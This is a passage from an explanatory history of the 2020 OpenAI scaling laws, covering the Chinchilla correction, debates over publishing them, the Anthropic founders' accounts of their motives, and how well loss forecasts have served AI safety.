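| Method | Exponent for model size | Range of best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
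| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also fit the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

(The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then adjusted it for the effect of batch size. Porian and colleagues reproduced the adjusted figure too, at 0.717.)

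The largest correction concerns the network's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left that layer out of their parameter and compute counts. It hardly matters in a large model, but it made up 93.5% of the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained. Omitting it made small models seem to have far fewer parameters and use far less compute than they did, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

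Warm-up distorted the results in the same direction. OpenAI's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total, so they needed extra text just to get through it. The best amount of text then rose only slowly with compute, and almost all additional compute seemed better spent on a larger model. The batch size was also too large for small models, which completed only a few hundred steps. Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run, the change DeepMind had thought important, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final version of the experiment didn't lower the learning rate at all and still matched DeepMind's result.

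Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by calculation. They started from DeepMind's formula and asked what OpenAI's researchers would have seen if it were true. From DeepMind's models, they estimated that the total number of parameters is about

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embedding parameters, which encode the vocabulary. At 10 million counted parameters, the uncounted ones are just as numerous. At a billion, they add only about 5%. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes, counted parameters as OpenAI had, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they used OpenAI's count.

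The two studies disagree about how much the choice of settings mattered, but both attribute the error to small models and to how OpenAI counted their parameters. OpenAI's October 2020 study of images, video and mathematics seemed to confirm the allocation rule but was a poor check on it, because it used the same counting method and long warm-up.

The 2020 paper could still give a reasonable forecast of loss, although an engineer who followed its allocation table would waste money. Porian and colleagues found that OpenAI's poor settings had made small models' losses too high, while leaving out some of the computation had made those models' compute use look too low. The two mistakes almost cancelled, perhaps by coincidence, so the curve of loss against compute nearly matched the corrected one.

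### What the mistake cost

Pearce and Song write that the discrepancy led to "vast amounts of compute" being "used inefficiently". Under the revised formula, a developer using an ideal split could have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60% of its compute, Gopher's with about half, and Megatron-Turing NLG's with about a third. These figures are approximate because they treat all three models as if their developers had used DeepMind's text and methods.

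Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a larger estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They calculated that replacing OpenAI's rule with DeepMind's gave a gain of about 3.7 times at 2023 compute levels, and that the gain grows with scale. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 rule, but acknowledged that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used. The actual waste was probably less, because the large models of 2021 were smaller than the rule implied.

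By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that replacing LSTMs with Transformers had brought a 352-fold gain by 2023. When they reverted several newer Transformer components to their older forms, the loss still fell at almost the same rate as compute increased. These results support OpenAI's view that most variations on the Transformer matter little. They also support the earlier warning sign from OpenAI's poor results with LSTMs, which suggested that changing to a different kind of network can matter a great deal.

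OpenAI's rule also made the models more expensive to use. A company pays to run a model every time a customer asks it something, and Chinchilla cost about a quarter as much to run as Gopher. The rule therefore encouraged companies to buy more computing power than they needed, both for training and for serving customers. But it may also have slowed them slightly, because a company that spends its budget badly gets a weaker model. DeepMind's correction gave everyone a better model for the same money, which also counts as an acceleration for anyone worried about a race.

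Researchers still disagree about the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling studies, reports that every curve-fitting choice the researchers examined affected the answer. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that keeps DeepMind's separate exponents for size and data but links the two terms in a way closer to OpenAI's. Its best ratio differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100 at the largest compute budgets. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) allows the exponent to change as budgets grow, in which case no single number would be right for every budget.

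Developers have moved even further from the 2020 advice. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of thumb after Chinchilla is about 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers use far more, accepting less efficient training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

### How much the publication changed

Critics of Anthropic's founders argue that the 2020 paper encouraged competitors to scale up their models. They accept that it contained no dangerous secret, but think that researchers who wanted more time for safety had no good reason to publish it, and that the founders were acting as capabilities researchers when they did.

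There is good evidence that the paper had a large effect. It gave managers asking for a hundred times more computing power a formula for the likely improvement, when previously they had little more than a hunch that it would help. Hoffmann and colleagues, some of whom had also built Gopher, wrote that the field had been training ever larger models "as a result" of the power law Kaplan and colleagues had shown. This is valuable evidence from a rival laboratory, though it appears in a paper's introduction and describes the field in general, not a particular decision at DeepMind. Porian and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with setting off an explosion of research on scaling. Chinchilla was part of that research, so publishing the flawed rule led a competitor to find a better one.

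However, much of the message was already public. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published power laws for language, speech and images in 2017. In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, by Jonathan Rosenfeld and three colleagues, gave a formula for a network's error based on model size and the amount of data. Rosenfeld's team showed that the formula could predict the error of larger networks from the results of smaller ones, for images as well as language. OpenAI added a systematic treatment of compute and a rule, which turned out to be wrong, for dividing it between model size and data.

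Companies were also building larger language models before the paper came out. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, Nvidia's Megatron-LM had 8.3 billion, and Google's T5 had 11 billion. Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model within weeks of the paper, too soon for the paper to have prompted it. OpenAI itself made the much larger increase to 175 billion parameters with GPT-3.

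GPT-3 was more convincing than any formula. Branwen had read the scaling papers but still had doubts until he saw GPT-3. If such an attentive reader had to see the model to be convinced, a board of directors probably did too. AI21 copied GPT-3's settings and tried to reproduce its training text, which it could have done without reading the January paper.

Hao's reporting in *Empire of AI* also gives more credit to GPT-3 than to the paper. Geoffrey Irving had circulated his memo on larger language models at DeepMind, but it was GPT-3 that convinced the laboratory to put more resources into them. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, proposed combining its scattered computing power to train one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Facebook researchers asked for similar resources, but their leaders weren't interested. These cases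 fit her conclusion that companies began investing without reservation only with ChatGPT, almost three years after the scaling paper.

Her account is compatible with the large models of 2021, because a company can pay for one very large training run without reorganising its business around scaling, and several did. The scaling results and GPT-3 seem to have persuaded researchers and some of their managers, while ChatGPT persuaded the people who controlled the largest budgets.

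Publishing the paper therefore had a smaller effect than doing the research. If OpenAI had kept the scaling laws to itself, it would still have had them when it planned GPT-3. Its May 2020 paper on that model plotted the same kind of curve over a much wider range, so competitors would have learned about four months later that scaling up improves performance. They would have lacked OpenAI's allocation table, but they didn't follow it closely, and doing so would have misled them.

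If nobody at OpenAI had done the research, the effect on other companies could have been greater than if OpenAI had only withheld the paper. OpenAI's leaders had several other reasons to want a very large model, but they would have had less evidence to offer colleagues who doubted the idea. GPT-3 might then have been smaller or come later, which would have given competitors less to copy. Critics who blame the scaling laws for the race have a stronger case if they cite the research's influence on GPT-3 than if they cite the paper's publication.

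If companies learned little from the paper that they wouldn't soon have learned from GPT-3, that weakens the charge that publishing it was reckless. It also weakens the best safety argument for publishing, because governments and safety researchers didn't gain much advance warning either.

### Anthropic's later policy

Anthropic, which several of the paper's authors went on to found, adopted a more restrictive policy. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into work on capabilities and two kinds of work on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish its capabilities research, so as not to speed up the development of more powerful AI. It counts anything that makes large language models more efficient as capabilities research.

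By that definition, much of the 2020 paper would count, because advice on how to get the lowest loss from a fixed budget is advice on efficiency. In its policy, Anthropic therefore concedes the critics' general point that publishing such work can speed up the field and that a company concerned about safety should take this into account.

The policy is not an admission that publishing the scaling laws was a mistake. Anthropic expressed no regret about it and, in the same document, used the laws as evidence that AI could soon become very powerful and that people should prepare. A reader could reasonably think this warning was worth publishing in 2020, when few people expected such rapid progress, but still oppose publishing further recipes in 2023, when the warning was widely known and more companies were ready to use the recipes. The word "generally" in the policy also allows exceptions.

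The policy of keeping methods secret is not good evidence of a safety motive, since a company that sells AI models also has a commercial reason for secrecy. Anthropic also said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That decision is better evidence of caution, because it meant giving up customers and publicity months before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic began to release Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

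## 2021 to 2026: how the authors have explained their reasons

### Leaving OpenAI

Anthropic's founders used the scaling results to plan their departure from OpenAI before any of them gave interviews about why they had studied scaling. In *Empire of AI*, Hao reports that Dario Amodei first raised the idea with Kaplan, a close friend and former roommate who worked part-time at OpenAI, and then approached his sister Daniela, Clark and a small group who shared his views on safety. After several discussions, they decided that if they were going to leave, they had to do it soon, because the scaling laws had put them "on a clock".

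Anjney Midha, who interviewed Amodei for a16z in September 2023, recalled that Amodei and Tom Brown had called him about three years earlier. Midha asked how much they would need to start a company, and Amodei said about $500. Midha took that to mean $500,000, but Amodei meant $500 million, roughly a hundred times what GPT-3 had cost in computing. Amodei and Brown, who both co-wrote the scaling paper, evidently believed its forecast, but someone who had studied the laws purely out of curiosity would have drawn the same conclusion about the disadvantage of waiting.

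The founders' stated reasons for leaving connect scaling with safety more directly. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that scaling alone was not enough. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said OpenAI had been coming to accept the first belief, while safety had always been part of its messaging. He denied that the group left over the Microsoft deal or because they opposed selling the technology, and said he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to bring powerful AI into the world, and how to make safety more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

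The complaints about Altman that Hao reports are compatible with Amodei's version, because people can object to how a colleague made a deal without objecting to the deal itself. But Hao also concludes that the split was about power and that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed, which Amodei doesn't give as a reason. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has questioned Hao's reliability, though that employee isn't a neutral judge either.

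Amodei's remark about recruiting also slightly weakens the best early evidence in his favour, the December 2018 article on OpenAI's website, because the article ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. If OpenAI talked about safety partly to attract staff, some of the article's language may have been meant to recruit. That probably wasn't its only purpose, since Amodei was already writing about safety before he joined the company.

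### 2022 and 2023: a podcast, a company statement and the Senate

The Amodeis gave an early public account of Anthropic in March 2022, in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Many of the podcast's listeners already worried about AI, so the siblings had a strong reason to stress safety.

In their 2022 interview, Daniela and Dario at first classified the scaling laws differently. Daniela said people knew the team for work such as GPT-3 and scaling laws, "but we'd also done a lot of different safety research", and gave *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. Her wording puts the scaling laws outside safety research. Dario then listed "characterizing scaling" as part of the founders' past safety work, alongside *Concrete Problems* and learning from human preferences. Later, Daniela also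 counted scaling laws among Anthropic's areas of safety research, because they could help predict which properties would emerge in models of different sizes. People don't weigh every word in an interview, but the founders don't seem to have had an agreed position at the time.

Dario said that scaling is central to how AI will progress, and so it "shapes the landscape for how to solve safety". If larger neural networks are the most likely route to powerful AI, safety researchers should study them rather than imagined systems of another kind. Before committing to this, they need to know whether scaling will continue to work. He said the group had been making this bet on "scaling plus safety" inside OpenAI, and had left to build an organisation devoted to it.

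He also gave a safety reason for studying how new abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, which Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned in 2020 without any reference to danger. A model with five billion parameters might always fail to add three-digit numbers, he said, while one with a hundred billion gets 70 or 80% of the sums right. He compared this with the worry that AI might change very fast as it approaches human level, and thought researchers could study such changes in existing models. In the same interview, he said that smooth scaling gives people a strong incentive to build large models, so by 2022 he recognised that the pattern his group had measured was encouraging the growth that worried him.

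Anthropic published an official history a year later in *Core Views on AI Safety*, written for a public that had just discovered ChatGPT. The history begins with a guess in the mid-2010s that total training compute might matter most. In 2019, several of the founders made this idea precise by developing the scaling laws, and the results helped justify training GPT-3. Anthropic did not explain why they wanted to make the idea precise.

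Anthropic wrote that many of its staff had believed very rapid progress was likely "since the discovery of scaling laws". For those people, the research seems to have produced or strengthened the concern, rather than the concern leading to the research. Anthropic added that in 2019 it had still seemed possible that AI would stall on problems such as logical reasoning, long-term memory or combining text with images.

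That December, the US Senate held a forum on AI alignment and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) repeated this history almost word for word but left out the sentence about GPT-3. He wrote that his colleagues had found a predictable way to make AI smarter, but didn't mention that they had then used the finding to justify building a much larger model. He warned, as Anthropic had in March, that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but didn't say whether he thought the scaling laws had done so.

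Kaplan had led the research, and he was writing for legislators who wanted to hear about catastrophic risk. If he thought of the scaling laws mainly as safety work, this was a good occasion to say so. That he didn't say so is only mild evidence that he saw them differently. He was reusing company text written to persuade people that AI would improve quickly, and the researchers' reasons for making the measurements would have added little to that argument.

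In the a16z interview, in front of an audience of start-up founders, Midha asked Amodei more pointedly how he could work so hard on scaling while urging that AI should not advance too fast. Amodei replied that the best solutions to safety problems almost always involve AI itself. For example, powerful models can help judge whether other models are behaving safely, or help researchers interpret the insides of weaker ones. He thought people who worked on safety theory separately from AI development had not been very successful. Someone could accept this argument for having powerful models without caring whether anyone could predict their loss.

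### The co-founders' filmed conversation

The most explicit claim that the scaling research had a safety motive comes from *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic filmed, probably in 2024, without an outside interviewer. The published transcript doesn't name the speakers, though some can be identified from what they say.

One co-founder recalls that making models bigger "kept on eerily working", first with GPT-2, then with the scaling laws and GPT-3, and that the group came to work closely together through these projects. Another calls the group "the blob of people that were making things work".

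The talk then turns to safety. One co-founder says that people at the time feared a powerful AI might not understand human values, or even be able to communicate with humans. Language models seemed promising because they would have to absorb a lot of what people know but don't state. Another says RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since the existing models weren't smart enough to train that way. One of the co-founders then adds that "the scaling work was done as part of the safety team" Dario had started at OpenAI. This person says the group thought forecasting AI trends was important for getting both themselves and the problem of safety taken seriously. Someone else answers, "Correct." The person who made the claim refers to Dario by name, so it was not Dario.

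Only the remark about forecasting gives a reason to measure scaling. The other remarks give reasons to build larger language models, which the group could have done without fitting scaling curves.

A former physicist in the group explains why a forecast might change minds about safety. The speaker says that to care about safety, "you have to believe that AI systems could actually be ...", and AI researchers had become wary of such ambitious ideas after the "AI winter", when hopes for the field collapsed. A sceptic might dismiss a story about superintelligent machines but find it harder to dismiss a straight line on a graph. One co-founder compares the situation with nuclear physics in 1939, when Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of an atomic bomb because it seemed far-fetched, while Leo Szilard took it seriously because he was worried about it.

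The founders' other memories make this motive more believable. One co-founder describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as "almost a kind of political project" and remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it, but no longer thinks the paper picked the right problems. Another remembers talking with Dario about AI before they worked together, and coming away thinking the subject was "much more serious than I realized". That conversation probably covered the "big blob of compute", parameter counts and the number of neurons in the brain. Someone remarks that Dario often has that effect on people. He was apparently using arguments about scale to persuade individuals before he had a scaling law to show them.

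One speaker says he wanted to help with AI safety in 2016 but worried that he wasn't good enough at mathematics. He is probably Tom Brown, judging by the engineering and start-up experience he describes. People at OpenAI told him he could contribute through engineering, and he joined. So at least one of the scaling paper's engineers had a safety reason for being at the company, though not necessarily for working on that project.

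Anthropic made the film to present itself to the public, and nobody in the room stood to gain from challenging a flattering account. But the speaker was describing events to colleagues who had lived through them, and one immediately agreed.

The wish to have "us taken seriously" could reflect a desire for influence inside OpenAI as well as concern for the public. A safety team that could predict which models would work had a stronger claim on OpenAI's computers and on its managers' attention. The group did gain influence, along with much of the responsibility for building GPT-3. According to Hao, OpenAI promoted Amodei to vice president of research soon after he proposed his plan for GPT-3.

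### Curiosity, conviction and competition

Kaplan gave a different explanation in June 2025, when he spoke to young entrepreneurs in San Francisco at an event run by Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. In the talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (Kaplan, 2025), he said the laws came about because he "was just asking the dumbest possible question". People in the 2010s kept saying that big data was important, so he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. Others had noticed that larger models did better, and he and his colleagues asked how much better. He said physicists learn to look at the big picture and ask naive questions. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

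He did not mention safety as a reason for the work. He called the result lucky, said its precision "really blew us away", and said it gave the group a lot of conviction that AI would keep getting smarter.

Kaplan told the entrepreneurs that he moved into AI because he had grown a little bored and frustrated with physics, where progress seemed slow, and because friends had persuaded him AI was becoming important. He says much the same in *Building Anthropic*, adding that he wanted to spend more time with his friends. Dario says there that he never explicitly pitched the field to Kaplan, but kept showing him results and pointing out how general the models were. In neither account did a warning about AI's dangers draw Kaplan in.

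Kaplan also told the entrepreneurs why a precise trend is valuable to a company. He called a better slope "the holy grail", because a developer who found one would gain a larger advantage over its competitors with every increase in compute. Under the 2020 exponent of 0.050, a thousand times more compute cuts the loss by 29%. If a new method raised the exponent to 0.060, the same increase would cut it by 34%. But a developer must measure the old slope accurately to know whether a new method has improved it. Kaplan also said he mostly uses scaling laws to find out whether something has gone wrong in training. He was speaking as chief science officer of a company in fierce competition, a position he didn't hold in 2019, so his remarks are better evidence of how he uses the laws now than of why he looked for them.

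Amodei has also described his early interest in scale as simple curiosity. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if a network had 30 million parameters, he wanted to try 50 million and "plot some graphs". He said anyone could have done it if someone had told them it was important.

He has also kept looking for an explanation of the results, a question that would interest a physicist whether or not the answer made AI safer. In 2023, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody really knew why scaling worked. He offered Fridman a guess, which he called "pure speculation", based on the electrical noise in a resistor, where fluctuations of many sizes occur in regular proportions. Language may have a similar structure. A few patterns, such as the word "the" or the agreement of nouns and verbs, are extremely common, while many others, such as the way an argument develops over a paragraph, are rarer.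 A small network learns only the common patterns, and each increase in size lets it learn slightly rarer ones. If the patterns become rarer at a smooth rate, the loss should fall smoothly too.

Unlike Kaplan, Amodei says he believed in scaling before the group measured it. He partly credits Sutskever, who he recalls saying in 2016 or 2017 that "the models just want to learn". Sutskever has since left OpenAI, and in November 2025 he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling between two ages of research. This describes how people worked but doesn't explain why.

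Someone who already believes in scaling has less need to find out whether it works and more need for evidence to convince others. Wanting such evidence is equally consistent with wanting people to take safety seriously and with wanting to persuade OpenAI's managers to pay for a much larger model, which Amodei also wanted to do in 2019.

### How the accounts compare with the earlier record

| Later claim | Evidence from the time | Assessment |
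|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety staff did the scaling work | Hernandez listed it among his safety team's projects in May 2020 | Corroborated |
| The group wanted forecasts so that people would prepare for powerful AI | McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei wrote this about their batch-size study in December 2018 | Corroborated for the earlier study, and probable for the later one |
| Forecasts would get the safety team itself taken seriously | No known statement | Memory alone |
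| RLHF was "the whole reason" for larger models | Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted models good enough to discuss human values | Corroborated as one reason, but not as the only one |
| Kaplan was following a physicist's curiosity | The 2018 and 2020 papers both give scientific reasons | Corroborated |
| Amodei believed in scaling by 2017 | His team's 2015 speech paper reported a power law for data | Partly corroborated, though the strength and date of his belief rest on memory |

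The claim about the safety team also has support from outside Anthropic. Hao writes that one of Amodei's teams began developing the scaling laws after its work on the growth of compute. But Amodei told Fridman that he and Sutskever had probably done the most to set OpenAI's research direction. Amodei, who was in charge of much of the company's safety work, was therefore also helping to decide which models it built, so the safety researchers were not a separate group observing its progress.

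The wish to be taken seriously is harder to reconcile with how OpenAI released the results. A group that hoped its graphs would make people worry about safety could have explained the connection in January 2020, as it had in 2018, but it didn't. The co-founders could reply that they mainly wanted to convince AI researchers, who would have trusted a plain result more than one that came with a warning. That is plausible given what they say about the field's distaste for grand claims, but none of them has said it was the plan.

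"The whole reason" is an exaggeration. Amodei also argued for scaling quickly to gain a lead over less careful rivals, and the other leaders who backed GPT-3 had their own reasons. The remark about forecasting comes moments later. The speaker was probably stressing how much RLHF mattered to the group, not ruling out other motives.

Kaplan simplified the events when he spoke to entrepreneurs in 2025. His own December 2018 paper cited Baidu's measurements, so he knew that other people had asked his "dumb" question and partly answered it. He had also put his name to that month's article about safety. He left both out of the talk, so his failure to mention safety there doesn't show that he had no concern about it in 2019. At most, it suggests that safety isn't the first thing he thinks of when he tells the story.

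Differences in audience explain some of the differences between these accounts, but not all. The Amodeis stressed safety to listeners who cared about it, and Kaplan stressed curiosity and competition to people starting companies. Yet Kaplan didn't mention a safety motive in his statement to the Senate, where it would have been most welcome. If the founders had invented the motive to protect their reputation, they would probably have used it there.

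These first-person explanations also come almost entirely from people who later founded Anthropic. Some of the best other witnesses later formed ties to it too. Hernandez went to work there after his 2020 interview, and Christiano became a trustee of the body that helps choose its board.

The motives are compatible. Kaplan could have wanted to know the shape of the curve while Amodei wanted evidence to show the sceptics, and both could have hoped the answer would help them build better models. People who ask a research question often have different reasons from those who find the computers and staff to answer it. The later accounts fit that division fairly well, with Kaplan talking about the question and his colleagues about the team that supported it. None of the founders has said whether they would still have done the research if they had expected it to make AI more powerful without making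 anyone more careful.

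## 2022 to 2026: whether predicting loss has helped safety

Enough has happened since 2022 to judge whether forecasts of loss have made AI safer. For such a forecast to prevent harm, four things have to be true:

- Training compute predicts a model's loss.
- The loss predicts what the model will be able to do.
- Those abilities predict how much harm the model could cause.
- Someone who can prevent the harm hears the warning and acts in time.

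A safety team or a government needs every step in this chain, while a company planning its next model needs only the start. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had tested only whether compute predicts loss.

### From compute to loss

OpenAI ran a demanding public test on GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers trained smaller models by the same method, using up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted the formula

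L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training text. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

This is better evidence than GPT-3's agreement with the 2020 formula, because the researchers made their prediction before they knew the result. Outsiders could learn that OpenAI was able to forecast its next model's loss, but they couldn't make the forecast themselves, because OpenAI's graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The company withheld the actual figure and the model's size, citing both competition and safety.

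OpenAI wrote that its "primary reason" for wanting predictable scaling was an engineering one, because a training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat while engineers adjust the settings. It also wrote that predicting capabilities accurately "is important for safety". It planned to register predictions before large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

A curve fitted to one training method can give wrong predictions when the method changes. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A researcher who tried it only in small runs would hardly notice the benefit.

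Forecasting loss by date is harder still. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI had just published for 13 of its models. Ajeya Cotra, whom the 2020 paper thanks for her comments, now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend from February to November would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new trend implies nearly 0.12.

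That doesn't contradict the scaling laws, because OpenAI may have used more compute, used it better, or both. Part of the change could also be an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. Even if the scaling laws hold, a government can't use them to predict when powerful AI will arrive unless somebody also forecasts spending and new methods.

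### From loss to abilities

The 2020 paper had warned briefly that a smooth loss curve could hide sudden changes in ability. Two years later, five of its ten authors helped write a whole paper about the problem, this time with harm as the subject. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave three examples:

| Task | Smaller models | Largest model |
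|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing would score 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The researchers compared this with the weather, in which a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task is such a small part of it that performance on the task can change quickly while the average hardly moves. The abilities that had appeared suddenly were harmless, but the researchers warned that dangerous ones might appear in the same way and that tests on smaller models would miss them. Developers might not notice such abilities even after training. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy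 game built on GPT-3, found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

The improvements in these examples may have been more gradual than they look. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows how steadily accuracy on addition improved in that range.

Ganguli and colleagues also wrote that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. They argued that this predictability drives rapid development, while the models' unpredictable abilities make the consequences hard to foresee. Critics of the scaling research say much the same. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Henighan and Dario Amodei, who had all worked on the 2020 paper, co-wrote the Ganguli paper within about two years. By then all five were at Anthropic and building large models themselves.

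Later in 2022, Jason Wei of Google and his colleagues collected dozens of similar cases and called them "emergent abilities". They meant abilities that small models lack and large ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p^10:

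| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When researchers count only perfect answers, performance stays near zero as models grow and then jumps, but scoring each token shows steady improvement. A suitable measurement can therefore give early warning of some abilities. But harm often depends on completing the whole task, so the jump still matters for misuse. Forecasters also have to know which task to measure before the ability appears.

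OpenAI's work on GPT-4 illustrates both points. Besides the loss, its researchers predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They found that

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, and that it starts at 2. The typical pass rate then rises from 14% to 37%, then 61%, then 78%. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute and registered their predictions before GPT-4's training had finished. They sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were accurate for most of them, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

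However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula works only for problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, because nobody can measure a trend in a pass rate of zero. It therefore can't predict when an ability will first appear, which is what a safety team most needs to know. OpenAI also acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on one test of reasoning, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

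Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer and other colleagues identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Whether a model picks the right answer also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and no wrong answer more than 0.20, while a larger model gives the right answer 0.40 but one wrong answer 0.45. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong.

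*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues more generally against relying on loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order. The paper shows that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. Other researchers now fit scaling laws directly to task scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which a model writes out its answer, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for the context the model receives. Such work may improve forecasts for known tasks, but researchers must still think of a task before they can forecast performance on it.

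### How later training weakened the connection

In 2023, most of a model's ability on exams still came from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers then began to use much more reinforcement learning, rewarding models for solving math and programming problems, and pretraining loss became a poorer guide to a model's abilities.

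*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) draw several comparisons from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI recently released. The scores come from an index that Anthropic calculates from many tests.

| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
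| GPT-4o and o3 | About the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The companies measured loss on different data, and the testers did not use the same settings for every model, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

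Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to models trained to reason. Measured by loss alone, OpenAI's progress would have seemed to stall. During 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but according to Radar Digital, progress on measures of capability did not speed up to the same extent. Researchers don't agree on why.

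### Compute in company policies and laws

Companies nevertheless built the scaling laws into their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold during training. Effective compute also counts gains from better methods, as in Hernandez and Brown's estimate, and Anthropic proposed to track it with measures such as loss. Under the 2020 formula, a fourfold increase lowers the loss by about 7%. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. McCandlish and later Kaplan, who had led the scaling research, served as the executive in charge of Anthropic's policy.

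This use of scaling laws assumes only that large changes in ability seldom happen without a noticeable change in effective compute. At least for pretraining, that is a much safer assumption than that someone can predict which ability will appear.

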